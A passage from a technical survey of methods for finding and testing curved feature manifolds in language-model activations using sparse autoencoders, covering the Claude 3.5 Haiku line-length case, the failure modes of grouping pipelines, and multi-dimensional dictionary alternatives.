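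These results support using paths that follow the data, but they are weaker evidence for a continuous curve. A path through the average activations for Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday passes through states the model often produces, so we would expect sensible outputs at those points. A path that visited Monday, Thursday and Tuesday would presumably produce those answers in that order too. The model's behaviour between neighbouring averages is what distinguishes a ring from seven separate states, and Gupta and colleagues' results there favoured separate states.

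Goodfire also ran the test in reverse, which avoids part of this problem. They treated each set of output probabilities as a point and measured the Hellinger distance between points, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The outputs formed seven clusters in a rough circle. Without using the circle in the activations, they searched for changes to the activation that moved the output around this output circle. The changes they found traced a similar curve, so the curve isn't only a product of choosing a curved path in advance.

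Most of these experiments used manifolds that researchers had found with labels. To test a discovered group $G$ directly, one can take a second token $y$ and swap only the group's partial reconstruction:

$$x' = x - \hat{x}_G(x) + \hat{x}_G(y).$$

Everything else in $x$ stays the same, including whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. The control repeats this with matched null groups, rescaled to change the activation by an equal amount. Without this control, a large effect might only mean that any large disturbance changes the output.

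### The line-length counter in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The most complete case so far is *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025), which studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens, not characters, so it has to track how many characters the current line contains, infer the permitted width from earlier lines, and compute whether the next word still fits.

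The first clue was a family of features that responded to position in the line. Each fired over a limited range of character counts that overlapped with its neighbours' ranges, and features for higher counts covered wider ranges. Place cells show the same kind of tiling. Gurnee and colleagues then averaged the activations for each character count up to 150. The averages lay along a twisting curve, and six principal components captured about 95% of their variance. The curve is intrinsically one-dimensional, but its extra bends help the model distinguish between counts, which fits Olah's argument for expecting such bends.

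The shape alone would prove little, because Karkada and colleagues' theory predicts such ripples for any ordered quantity whose similarity falls with distance, and they cite this curve as an example. The interventions are stronger evidence. Removing the curve's subspace hurt the prediction of line breaks much more than the prediction of other tokens. Replacing an activation's component in that subspace with the average for another count changed whether the model predicted a line break, as though the line were longer or shorter.

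Gurnee and colleagues also traced how later parts of the model use the curve. The model represents the line width on a separate curve, stored at earlier line breaks. An attention head compares two tokens by taking the dot product of a vector from each, and certain heads first rotate the curve for the current character count relative to the curve for the width. The dot product is then largest when the count is a little below the width, so the head attends to an earlier line break when the current line is nearly full. One head gives only a coarse estimate of how many characters remain, but several heads with different offsets together give a finer one.

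The model then compares the remaining space with the length of the next word. It represents these two quantities in nearly perpendicular subspaces. In the combined space, a flat boundary separates the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't, so a linear operation can determine whether the word fits.

This account also led to a prediction about mistakes that couldn't have come from a plot of the curve. Some of the heads that count characters attend to the previous line break, and Gurnee and colleagues found that inserting "@@", a marker common in listings of code changes, could draw their attention away from it and disrupt the line-break prediction.

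The case shows how much evidence is possible, but it doesn't show that unsupervised grouping works. The researchers chose a task with a known quantity, computed the correct count for every token, and used those counts to draw the curve. Someone starting with an unlabelled group first has to guess what quantity the group represents.

### A protocol for one hypothetical group

Suppose a co-firing pipeline returns 800 groups for Llama-3.1-8B. One group has 14 features, and its partial reconstructions form a curve that seems to run from "whisper" to "deafening". The hypothesis is that position on the curve represents loudness. The tests below start with those that take the least work. Their thresholds are judgement calls, and the researcher should set them before seeing the results.

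1. Draw the curve again from documents that played no part in the grouping, and have someone rate 200 of the sentences for loudness without seeing it. A rank correlation of 0.8 between the ratings and position on the curve would be encouraging. Drop the group if it is 0.2.
2. Measure how closely the points follow a single curve, and do the same for 15,999 null groups matched on size, firing rate and direction similarity. With a Bonferroni correction for 800 groups, drop it if even one null group scores as high.
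3. Write sentences that combine five levels of loudness with ten sources of sound, such as engines, crowds and kettles. Drop the group if changing the source moves the points more than changing the loudness does, because it is then probably a topic community.
4. Train four more SAEs with different seeds and one of a different type, and rerun the whole pipeline on each. The individual features needn't match. Drop the group if fewer than three of the five runs return one that puts the same sentences in roughly the same order.
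5. Take "The music was a whisper, so she had to" and swap in the group's partial reconstruction from a sentence about deafening music. The model should now favour words such as "cover" over words such as "lean". Drop the group if rescaled swaps with matched null groups shift these probabilities just as much.
6. Steer from "whisper" to "deafening" along the curve, and again in a straight line. If the straight line gives the same gradual change without making unrelated words more likely, drop the claim that there is a curved manifold. One direction for loudness is a simpler explanation.
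7. Look for the attention heads or later layers that account for the effect in step 5, and vary the loudness they receive. Failing to find them isn't a reason to give up, since something must be reading the group if the swap works. But drop the claim of a continuous scale if every part that reads the group responds only to whether the sound is loud or quiet.

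## Which structure these methods miss

Tests like these apply only to groups that a pipeline returns, so they can't detect a manifold that the pipeline misses altogether. A pipeline may miss a manifold because of the SAE, the affinity, the way it forms and filters groups, or the text it runs on. Researchers have measured some of these failures, while others are only inferred from how the methods work.

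| Stage | What the pipeline misses | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | Structure left in the reconstruction error | Large errors measured, but no manifold located in them |
| SAE | Rare concepts that receive no features | Measured for rare words, only modelled for competition with manifolds |
| SAE | Structure hidden by massive activations | Measured, but the effect on grouping is only expected |
| Affinity | Features with perpendicular or opposite directions | Measured |
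| Affinity | Dependence among three features at once | Constructed example |
| Affinity | The boundary between concepts that always occur together | Measured on synthetic data for correlated concepts |
| Grouping | Features that serve two manifolds | Expected |
| Grouping | Very small or high-dimensional groups | Follows from the thresholds |
| Grouping | Points that a more specific feature absorbs | Absorption measured, but holes in manifolds only expected |
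| Data | Structure missing from the SAE's training text | Measured for whitespace in code |
| Data | Concepts too rare in ordinary text | Expected |
| Data | Variables that unfold over many tokens | Mostly expected |

### Structure left in the reconstruction error

Every pipeline groups SAE features, so it can't find structure that the features leave out. A sparsity penalty can make such an omission permanent. Suppose an activation has a component of size $s$ along a direction that no feature covers. Under the L1 loss, a new feature firing there with strength $f$ would lower the squared error by $2sf - f^2$ and raise the penalty by $\lambda f$. If $s$ never exceeds $\lambda/2$, adding the feature never lowers the loss. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* derives a more general condition under which an SAE can stably leave a concept in the reconstruction error.

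These methods may easily miss small bends in a manifold. If a few features act as coordinate axes for a ring, the autoencoder may not learn another feature for a slight ripple out of the ring's plane. This is less of a problem when features tile the ring, each covering a small section, because each feature's direction can include the ripple in its section.

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) measured the errors of 329 public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. They fitted a linear map from each activation to the SAE's error. Depending on the SAE, the map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the errors, which suggests that SAEs largely fail to learn some sizeable flat subspaces. In the middle layers they focused on, the part of the error that the map couldn't predict stayed roughly constant as SAEs grew wider at the same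 sparsity. Larger SAEs also had high error on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. Training a bigger SAE therefore won't necessarily recover the missing structure.

None of this shows that the error contains a manifold. Engels, Smith and Tegmark trained new SAEs on the unpredictable part of the error, and the features were less interpretable. This part could be noise, or it could have structure that SAEs describe badly. A more direct check would run labelled weekday prompts and average the errors for each day. If the averages formed a ring, the error would contain part of the weekday circle.

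The overall score can't replace this check, because it barely changes when an SAE misses a rare concept. Suppose a concept is present on one token in 1,000 and accounts for 20% of the variance on those tokens. It then contributes 0.02% of the total variance. An SAE that explains 85% of the total variance could miss the concept completely, and the concept would account for only 1/750 of the unexplained variance.

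### Rare concepts and the competition for features

An SAE has a limited number of features and tends to learn common concepts first. Engels, Smith and Tegmark cite earlier work at Anthropic, which found that how often a chemical element, city, animal or food occurs predicts whether an SAE learns it. An SAE can miss part of a manifold this way, because whether it learns a tile for a rare value depends on the frequency of that value alone.

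Manifolds may also cause the shortage. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath treat training as the allocation of a budget. Concept $i$ is present with probability $p_i$ and receives $n_i$ of the SAE's $N$ features, which leaves a loss of $L_i(n_i)$ whenever it is present. If each feature serves one concept and the concepts lie in perpendicular subspaces, the SAE should minimise

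$$\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = N.$$

A concept with a single direction needs one feature and gains nothing from a second. A manifold may keep gaining as the SAE tiles it more finely. The model's main version assumes that

$$p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)} \quad \text{and} \quad L_i(n) = n^{-\beta},$$

so $\alpha$ measures how quickly concepts become rare, and $\beta$ how quickly extra features reduce the loss. The best allocation gives concept $i$ a number of features proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}$.

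The outcome depends on which exponent is larger. If $\alpha < \beta$, the number of concepts with at least one feature grows in proportion to $N$. If $\beta < \alpha$, it grows only as

$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)},$$

and most features end up on common manifolds. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, an SAE with ten times as many features finds only five times as many concepts, and about a third of all its features go to the most common manifold.

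Suppose a manifold is present on 10% of tokens, with $\beta = 0.05$, and a single-direction concept occurs on one in a million tokens, where its feature reduces the loss by 1. The manifold will receive about 3,300 features before the rare concept gets its first. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case with one very common manifold, where all other concepts were single-direction, and found that an SAE with 100 million features discovered only 3 million concepts.

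They don't claim that real SAEs are in this regime, and their evidence points both ways.

To estimate $\alpha$, they sorted the features of public Gemma SAEs by firing frequency and measured slopes between $-0.57$ and $-0.74$, which they translated into an $\alpha$ of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. This looks like a mistake, because the model's exponent is $-(1+\alpha)$, so those slopes would give an $\alpha$ between $-0.43$ and $-0.26$, well inside the harmless regime. The paper also notes that feature frequencies are a poor guide to concept frequencies, because tiling and absorption distort them. A more speculative estimate, based on how quickly language models improve with size, gives an $\alpha$ of 0.07 or 0.34.

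To estimate $\beta$, Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on hollow spheres. In six to eight dimensions, the loss was still falling at 10,000 features, and $\beta$ was about 0.05, below both speculative values. But when the distance from the origin also varied, the loss stopped falling at about two features per dimension, or four for a circle. They think this is probably the strongest argument against the harmful regime, since real concepts seem to vary in intensity. They are unsure what effect ripples would have.

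They also looked for crowding directly. Thousands of features on one low-dimensional manifold should have near neighbours with a cosine similarity close to 1, but few features in the Gemma SAEs did. This is good evidence against crowding on circles and surfaces, but weaker evidence against crowding on the high-dimensional spheres that caused the problem. Even 10,000 random directions in eight dimensions are typically about 20° from their nearest neighbours, a cosine similarity of only 0.94, so the question remains open.

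### Massive activations

A few tokens, often the first in a text, have massive activations, which are extremely large values in a handful of dimensions. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that these can put up to 99.9% of the variance along the first principal component. An SAE can then score almost perfectly by rebuilding that component alone. If the component holds a share $w_1$ of the variance and the SAE rebuilds it exactly, the unexplained share of everything else is

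$$\frac{1}{1-w_1}$$

times the reported figure. Their SAEs for the open model Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the first component unexplained.

TopK SAEs also waste features on this component. Two features with directions $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.6, -0.8)$, each firing at 2.5, rebuild the point $(3, 0)$ exactly, because their second coordinates cancel. A single feature along the first axis does the same with a total strength of 3 instead of 5. An L1 penalty would favour the single feature, but TopK doesn't penalise strength. Delisle and Tan found 38 to 106 such partly aligned features in each of ten models, and almost none of them recurred in a second training run. In three of the models, features aligned at least slightly with the component took up about 63 of the 64 available places on tokens with massive activations.

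Delisle and Tan didn't test grouping methods, but co-firing graphs seem especially vulnerable. Dozens of features that fire on the same few tokens would form a tight community whose partial reconstructions lie close to a line, so it would pass a check for low dimension without representing any concept. The text-opening marker that Clarke and colleagues had to exclude in Gemma may have been a mild case of this.

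The repair removes the first component before training and adds it back to the reconstruction afterwards. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much their removal harms the model and measured what share of the top 50 recurred in another run. In the affected models, the repair raised this share from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

The problem doesn't affect every SAE. For the public Gemma Scope and Llama Scope SAEs, leaving out the first component typically raised the unexplained share of the variance by only 2–5%. The Llama SAEs of Bhalla and colleagues mostly explained around 85% of the variance. They would have explained more if one component had held nearly all the variance and they had rebuilt it accurately.

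### Whether dense features are noise

Some SAE features fire on more than 10% of tokens, and many of these fire on far more. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether these dense features are an accident of training. They removed the subspace spanned by the dense features from Gemma 2 2B's activations and trained a new SAE on what was left, and it learned almost no dense features. When they instead removed the subspace of an equal number of ordinary features, the new SAE learned dense features again. The dense features therefore come from something in the activations, and filtering them out before grouping because they co-occur with everything could discard real structure.

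Several kinds of dense features are interpretable. Some track how far a token is from the start of its sentence, paragraph or text, and a pair in a late layer tracks the uncertainty of the model's next-token prediction. A manifold search should find continuous quantities like these, but a frequency filter would delete them. Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense features, however, and they suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse ones.

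Because feature strengths can't be negative, an SAE often represents a line with two features that point in nearly opposite directions, one for each end. Their cosine is close to $-1$, so a cosine threshold of 0.5 leaves them unlinked. They also rarely fire together. If each fires on 40% of tokens and never with the other, their phi coefficient is $-0.67$, so a graph built from positive co-firing doesn't link them either. Ising couplings would link them, because the pipeline uses the couplings' absolute values.

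### Dependence that pairs don't show

Clustering by cosine similarity can miss features that point in opposite directions, as well as the nearly perpendicular features of a compactly captured manifold. Affinities based on firing can find both kinds, but they are limited to comparing features two at a time.

Let $A$ and $B$ be independent, each equal to $+1$ or $-1$ with probability one half, and let $C = AB$. Four patterns occur, all equally often:

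| $A$ | $B$ | $C$ |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 |

Any two columns contain each of the four possible combinations exactly once, so the correlation and mutual information between every pair of variables are zero. Yet any two of the variables determine the third. An Ising model fitted to this data has all its couplings set to zero and assigns equal probability to all eight patterns, although half of them never occur. The four patterns that do occur are the corners of a regular tetrahedron, so these methods miss a shape as well as a statistical dependence.

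SAE features rarely fire half of the time, but the same problem can arise with features that fire rarely. Suppose three features each fire on 1% of tokens, and any two fire together on one token in 10,000, as they would by chance. If the third always fires when the other two do, pairwise statistics still can't detect the dependence. Adding a term for every triple would detect it, but an SAE with 32,768 features has almost six trillion triples.

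### Concepts that always occur together

Every place has both a latitude and a longitude. Suppose a model stores them separately and an SAE tiles each one. A feature for northern latitudes then fires alongside features for eastern or western longitudes, but never alongside a feature for southern latitudes. With a window of one token, every direct co-firing link joins a latitude feature to a longitude feature, so the two concepts end up in one group.

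Conditioning on other features helps only if the SAE has a feature for the shared context, such as one for places in general. In Jerpelea and Ananthram's synthetic data, grouping worked less well even when concepts only tended to occur together. When two concepts always occur together, the firing of their features can help separate them only through the values the concepts take. If those values are independent, the separability test of Engels, Michaud and colleagues could afterwards split a group that mixes the two concepts.

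### What grouping breaks or discards

Louvain, Leiden and spectral clustering put each feature in exactly one group, which is a problem if a feature helps represent two manifolds. Bhalla and colleagues found features that respond to the last digit of a year, and these could plausibly also respond to the last digit of an age or a price. A partition would assign them to one of these manifolds and leave gaps in the others. These gaps can be large when a manifold has few features. If three features spaced 120° apart reconstruct a circle and one is assigned to another group, the remaining two can exactly reconstruct only a third of the circle. Algorithms that allow overlapping groups would avoid this problem.

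Filters then remove some groups that were formed correctly. The study of the co-firing graph with 814 communities excluded any with fewer than four features. Three features are enough to capture a circle, and one or two may be enough for temperature, so this rule discards the manifolds that the SAE represents with the fewest features. Levinson's simplex search kept only clusters with an estimated dimension of at least three, which rules out a circle centred on the origin.

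At the other extreme, Bhalla and colleagues look for a sharp drop in the spectrum after the first few components. A sphere that fills eight dimensions has eight equal components, so its spectrum doesn't drop until the ninth. Even the ring predicted from text statistics has much of its variance outside its main plane.

Hierarchy among features causes a different problem. Suppose a general feature for cold weather has direction $(1, 0)$, a feature for water has direction $(0, 1)$, and the activation for "32 degrees Fahrenheit" is $(0.8, 0.6)$. The two features can reconstruct it with a total strength of 1.4, but a dedicated feature for the freezing point needs a strength of only 1. In a TopK SAE, it also takes up one of the $k$ active features instead of two. Training for sparsity therefore favors letting the specific feature absorb this case, so the general cold-weather feature doesn't fire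 where it should. If the grouping then puts the freezing-point feature with ice and water, the temperature curve has a gap at 32 degrees.

Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, measured absorption in SAEs for three image encoders. They linked general features to specific ones by how often the general feature fires when the specific one does. They found both all-or-nothing absorption and a soft form, in which both features fire but the general one tends to be weaker when the specific one is stronger. Matryoshka SAEs reduced all-or-nothing absorption but not soft absorption. For a continuous concept, soft absorption would cause a dip in a feature's response curve where it should be smooth, and could make a real manifold fail a test for smoothness. However, the study didn't test continuous concepts or language.

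Their results also show how much a co-firing method depends on the type of SAE. Most types gave hierarchies with only about two levels. One type, based on matching pursuit, discourages similar features from firing together and produced no links for the image encoder CLIP.

### Concepts that the text doesn't show

An SAE lacks features for structure that is missing from its training text. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* tested an SAE trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, on other datasets. The clearest signs of missing structure came from features that respond to formatting or byte-level information in web pages but to whitespace in code. The SAE had no proper features for that whitespace, although indentation is an ordered quantity that could well lie on a curve.

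Rarity matters again when the pipeline gathers its statistics, because a real manifold could produce too few joint firings for any affinity to detect. Bhalla and colleagues drew the temperature manifold from 150 prompts that differ only in the number. If ordinary text states a temperature once in 100,000 tokens, their 500 million training tokens would contain 5,000 examples, or about 33 for each of the 150 values. A grouping run on 10 million tokens would include 100 examples, fewer than one per value.

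Templates also determine which token's activation to use. In the temperature prompts, the activation comes from the final word, "outside", after the model has read the whole sentence. In ordinary text, the relevant token could be anywhere.

Some variables may not be visible at any single token. A passage in which the temperature rises from 40 to 50 to 60 degrees gives the same three points on a curve as one in which it falls from 60 to 50 to 40. Pipelines that treat tokens as separate samples can't tell these passages apart unless an activation also encodes the trend. Models do sometimes encode such running summaries. For example, Bhalla and colleagues used labels to find a manifold for sentence length. To recover concepts that extend over time, they point to two recent methods that use temporal information when learning features, including one from Lubana and colleagues (2025).

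Sun and colleagues found context-dependent features in Gemma that are the best evidence that single tokens can be misleading. These dense features fire over long stretches of text and seem to stand for whatever the current topic is. The researchers steered the model towards one feature of an opposite pair, then asked another language model which feature's example passages the output resembled. For the 11 pairs that responded best to steering, the second model found the answer unclear in 2–5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 53–80% when they came from other texts. If such a feature means different things in different documents, statistics pooled over a corpus will mix those meanings.

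### How many manifolds the pipelines find

Recall is the share of existing manifolds that a method finds. Bhalla and colleagues list nine labelled manifolds in Llama-3.1-8B: colours, temperature, age, geography, days, years, formality, sentence length and political bias. They show that the Ising pipeline recovered three but don't say what happened to the other six, so it would be wrong to report a recall of one third. Even if it had recovered exactly three, a 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate would run from about 7% to 70%. The nine are also concepts that researchers thought to look for, which probably makes them more common and easier to recognise than most concepts.

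Missed manifolds are easier to measure in synthetic data, where the full list of manifolds is known. Bhalla and colleagues report that their recovered groups reproduce every type of shape in the 48-manifold benchmark, but they don't say how many of the manifolds were recovered. Jerpelea and Ananthram's scores are more informative because they average over all 128 concepts, including those that no group matches well. Neither dataset has the rare concepts, hierarchies and uneven text that a real model handles.

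To build a benchmark for recall, researchers would need a fixed list of manifolds before running any pipeline. They would have to establish these manifolds without an SAE, for example with labelled prompts and interventions. They could add more by planting variables in a model's training text, as Jerpelea did. The list should include rare concepts, high-dimensional manifolds, and pairs that always occur together. About 100 manifolds would be enough to estimate a recall of 50% to within ten percentage points. The pipelines would have to run on ordinary text, without the prompts used to define the list.

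The benchmark would also need a rule for when a group matches a manifold. The rule could require the group's partial reconstructions to explain at least 80% of the manifold's variance on text where the concept is present, and to stay near zero where it is absent. Without the second condition, a single group containing every feature would have perfect recall.

Finally, it should record the step at which each missing manifold was lost. Suppose 80 of 100 manifolds survive in the SAE's reconstruction, the affinity links the features of 50, the partition keeps 40 intact, and 30 pass the filters. The affinity step then loses the most manifolds, 30, and a better SAE could recover at most 20 of the 70 missing ones.

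## Learning multi-dimensional units directly, and the case for single features

Grouping can start only after an SAE has divided a manifold among its features, and that division causes some of the losses described above. Several research teams have therefore trained dictionaries in which a single unit spans several dimensions. Others argue that single features are enough, and that curved shapes come from the patterns in which those features fire.

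### Blocks of directions

The block-sparse featurizer of Fel and colleagues divides the code into $G$ blocks of $b$ numbers. Block $g$ has $b$ directions of its own, the rows of a matrix $D_g$, and the reconstruction is

$$\hat{x} = \sum_g z_g D_g.$$

Ideally, training would minimise

$$\tfrac12\|x-\hat x\|^2 + \lambda \cdot (\text{number of blocks with } z_g \ne 0),$$

which charges once for each active block, wherever the point lies inside it. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) compares such blocks with SAEs in robot-control models and treats an SAE as the case $b = 1$.

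Finding the exact minimum is intractable, so Fel and colleagues built three approximations:

- The vanilla version keeps the $k$ blocks whose vectors $z_g$ are longest.
- The Grassmannian version does the same, but makes the directions within a block perpendicular and uses them for the encoder too.
- The group-lasso version shortens every $z_g$ by a fixed amount, drops those that reach zero, and adds a penalty on the total length.

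All three allow negative strengths, so one block of two directions can rebuild a whole circle centred on the origin. An SAE needs at least three directions to do this. An SAE can also lower its L1 penalty by tiling the circle more finely, but finer tiling doesn't lower a block's penalty, because the length of $z_g$ is the same at every point of the circle.

On synthetic sums of manifolds, the best-matching blocks explained 93–97% of the variance in each concept's contribution, compared with about 53% for a TopK SAE. Fel and colleagues then trained the featurizers on vision models. Bigger blocks always improve reconstruction, so they compared total description length, the number of bits needed to describe the activations to a given accuracy. Blocks gave shorter descriptions than single directions.

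In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun report that about 32,000 concepts in the vision model DINOv3 had an average stable rank of two to four, and rarely more than four even with blocks of 16. Stable rank is usually the total variance divided by the variance along the largest component, so a low value doesn't rule out small bends in other dimensions. For example, the ring predicted from text statistics has ripples in arbitrarily many dimensions, but its stable rank can be as low as 3.3. The DINOv3 figures come from images and may not apply to text.

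Their most instructive case is InceptionV1, an older image classifier with neurons that each detect curves at one orientation. The neurons and SAE features each cover part of the range of orientations, while one block covers the whole range. Other components of the block complete two or more cycles per full turn, which explains why some neurons respond again after 180°. We would expect such harmonics from any ring on which similarity depends only on distance, but having them all in a single block is still useful.

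Someone has to choose the block size. If it is too small, several blocks tile one manifold, and if too large, one block can absorb two concepts that usually occur together. The axes inside a block are also arbitrary, because rotating the directions and the coordinates together leaves the output unchanged. To interpret a block, a person has to make sense of a cloud of points instead of one feature. Blocks can also split, as SAE features do. Jerpelea and Ananthram propose blocks of unequal size and a different rule for selecting blocks, Tournament Top-K, which reduced splitting significantly.

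### Quadratic features

Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, replace each direction with a symmetric matrix $W_i$. The strength of unit $i$ is

$$z_i = x^\top W_i\, x,$$

and the autoencoder rebuilds the table of products $xx^\top$ instead of $x$ itself:

$$xx^\top \approx \sum_i z_i W_i.$$

If $u$ and $w$ are perpendicular unit vectors in the plane of a circle, the matrix $uu^\top + ww^\top$ gives every point on the circle the same strength, equal to the circle's squared radius. We can then find the plane from the matrix's eigenvectors, without any data.

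That one strength doesn't determine where on the circle a point lies. For a circle of radius 1, the best multiple of this matrix leaves half of the squared Frobenius norm of $xx^\top$ unexplained, and opposite points have the same $xx^\top$. Dooms and colleagues recover the position by projecting the original activations onto the leading eigenvectors. As with groups of SAE features, this projection also picks up other concepts that overlap with that space.

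The target also fits poorly with the idea that concepts add. If two concepts contribute $p$ and $q$, the product contains the cross terms $pq^\top$ and $qp^\top$ as well as $pp^\top$ and $qq^\top$. With ten perpendicular contributions of equal length, cross terms make up 90% of the squared size of the target. A bilinear autoencoder therefore has to use much of its capacity to represent which concepts occur together.

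Dooms and colleagues trained theirs on Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model from Alibaba, with 8,192 units and fewer than 20 million tokens of web text. They compared three types:

- atomic, where each $W_i$ comes from one direction
- composite, where each $W_i$ is a sparse mixture, with 0.1% of the possible weights non-zero
- quadratic, with no such restriction

Reconstruction improved in that order at every layer they tested. Each type is more flexible than the one before, so the order alone is weak evidence for manifolds. Five dimensions captured most composite units well. The unrestricted units gave the best reconstruction, but they had high rank and were harder to interpret.

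One of the composite units they describe places uses of the word "drug" between coffee, smoking and alcohol. Another responds to references to the USA and contains a separate cluster for each token of "U.S.", so it is multi-dimensional but not really a curve. They leave causal tests to future work.

Learning the groups during training did not make them reproducible either. Individual units agreed by only 15–50% between autoencoders that differed only in their sparsity penalty. When the penalties were similar, though, the spaces spanned by all the units together agreed by more than 90%. Gerasimov and colleagues saw the same contrast among the unstable features of ordinary SAEs.

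### Regions of activation space

A mixture of factor analysers (MFA) divides the activations themselves into regions. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, model an activation in region $k$ as

$$x = \mu_k + W_k z + \varepsilon,$$

where $\mu_k$ is the region's centre, the ten columns of $W_k$ are directions in which points vary around it, $z$ holds the ten coordinates, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Training chooses the regions that make the observed activations most probable. They fitted 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions to 100 million activations from each of two layers of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

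Some regions were narrow, such as one for the word "National" in different contexts, and others covered a theme such as film genres. Wider concepts spanned several regions. Of 670 regions, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours. To recover a concept such as emotion, Shafran and colleagues linked neighbouring centres in a graph, so an MFA's regions may still need grouping after training.

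An MFA also assigns each activation mainly to one region, so it has the same difficulty as clustering points. "Tuesday in March" belongs to two manifolds, and an MFA can represent that only by giving the combination its own region or by using some of a region's ten local coordinates. In Fel and colleagues' synthetic test, the published form of MFA failed to recover the manifolds, though a version with block sparsity did much better. MFAs are also large. With 32,000 regions in Llama's 4,096 dimensions, the centres and local directions take about 1.4 billion parameters, roughly five times as many as an SAE with 32,768 features.

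Shafran and colleagues judged 96% of an MFA's reconstruction interpretable, weighted by the size of each part, compared with 29% for public SAEs. But the criteria differed: for the MFA's local part, people judged whether an activation's nearest neighbours shared a concept, while for the SAEs, a language model judged whether each feature's automatic description fitted the text.

### Comparisons with grouped features

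Of these papers, only Jerpelea and Ananthram's includes a comparison with unsupervised groups of SAE features on the same data. The data were synthetic, and blocks beat groups based on partial correlation, by a larger margin when concepts were correlated. None of the papers makes this comparison on a language model.

In Goodfire's toy test, a block of size $g$ beat the SAE's best $g$ directions, even though choosing the best directions gives the SAE an advantage that no unsupervised method has. But if the SAE's feature strengths are non-negative, it needs more directions than a block does to rebuild a centred circle, so allowing it $g+1$ features would be fairer.

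Shafran and colleagues tested whether each method could isolate a variable the model uses, such as the continent a city is in. A procedure trained on labels chose a sparse set of SAE features or MFA components, so the chosen SAE features were in effect a supervised group. The scores are percentages.

| Variable | Gemma, SAE | Gemma, MFA | Llama, SAE | Llama, MFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 71.7 | 85.7 | 70.6 | 81.6 |
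| Language | 58.9 | 64.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 |
| Country | 56.1 | 60.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 |
| Position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question | 64.9 | 80.2 | 65.6 | 70.5 |

The MFA scored highest every time, but it had been trained on the benchmark's own training data, while the SAE scores came from earlier work. The first three variables are also categories, and in Gemma the centres alone did about as well on them as the full MFA, so those results are little evidence of how well it captures curves. But on the multiple-choice task, using only the centres cut the score from 80% to 39%.

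### Fitting a manifold with labels

With labels, one can estimate a manifold without dividing up the whole activation. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, starts from activations $x_i$ with known concept values $c_i$, such as years. The method looks for a smooth function $f$ of the value that a linear probe can predict, by minimising

$$\sum_i \big(f(c_i) - w^\top x_i - b\big)^2$$

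plus penalties on large $w$ and wiggly $f$. Each $f$ must have mean zero and variance one, and must be uncorrelated with those already found. A second regression finds the direction $u_k$ along which the activations change with $f_k$, and the estimated manifold is

$$\hat\phi(c) = u_1 f_1(c) + \dots + u_d f_d(c).$$

For a perfect circle, the two functions would be a sine and a cosine.

Modell applied this to layer 16 of Llama 2-7b, using the release dates of 29,503 songs, films and books and the coordinates of 17,381 places in the United States, and trained on half of each set. The best-predicted function of time was close to the year itself. After a rotation that made the functions easier to read, five of them roughly separated the decades, though the linear predictions explained only 34–44% of their variance on new works. Adding points from the estimated curve to the activations of 1,400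 titles shifted the model's answers towards chosen years, most strongly around layers 8 and 14.

The method requires labeled examples, and Modell estimates that a large model might need tens of thousands of them. It also assumes that the concept is independent of everything else in the activation. For example, if older titles are more often books, the curve for time will include some of the difference between books and songs.

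The probe could still be a useful check on an unsupervised group. Once someone has guessed what the group represents, they can label new text, fit the curve to whole activations, and measure how much of the curve the group's partial reconstructions explain. Fitting the probe to the strengths of the group's features instead would take far fewer labels. The hypothetical loudness group would have 14 inputs instead of 4,096, so 200 ratings might be enough. The probe can't help with a group that nobody can name, and Modell did not compare it with clustered SAE features.

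### The case for single features

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, by Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, starts from the linear representation hypothesis. Every activation is $x = Az$, where the columns of $A$ are fixed directions called atoms, and the strengths $z$ are non-negative with at most $K$ above zero. For some constant $\gamma > 0$, every vector $v$ with at most $2K$ non-zero entries must also satisfy

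$$\|Av\| \ge \gamma\|v\|,$$

so no combination of up to $2K$ atoms can cancel out.

From this, they prove that if every combination of $K$ atoms occurs with sufficiently varied strengths, the atoms are essentially unique. Any smaller dictionary that describes the activations exactly sometimes needs at least twice as many active features. They also prove that an SAE with $m$ features and a suitable budget recovers every atom whose frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all atoms outside the $m$ most common. Larger SAEs should therefore keep the common features of smaller SAEs and add rarer ones.

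They tested this on two text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 features had a match in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different data shared 26–59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for principal components. Some general features disappeared as the SAEs grew and then came back in the largest ones. They did not test whether activations inside a language model behave the same way.

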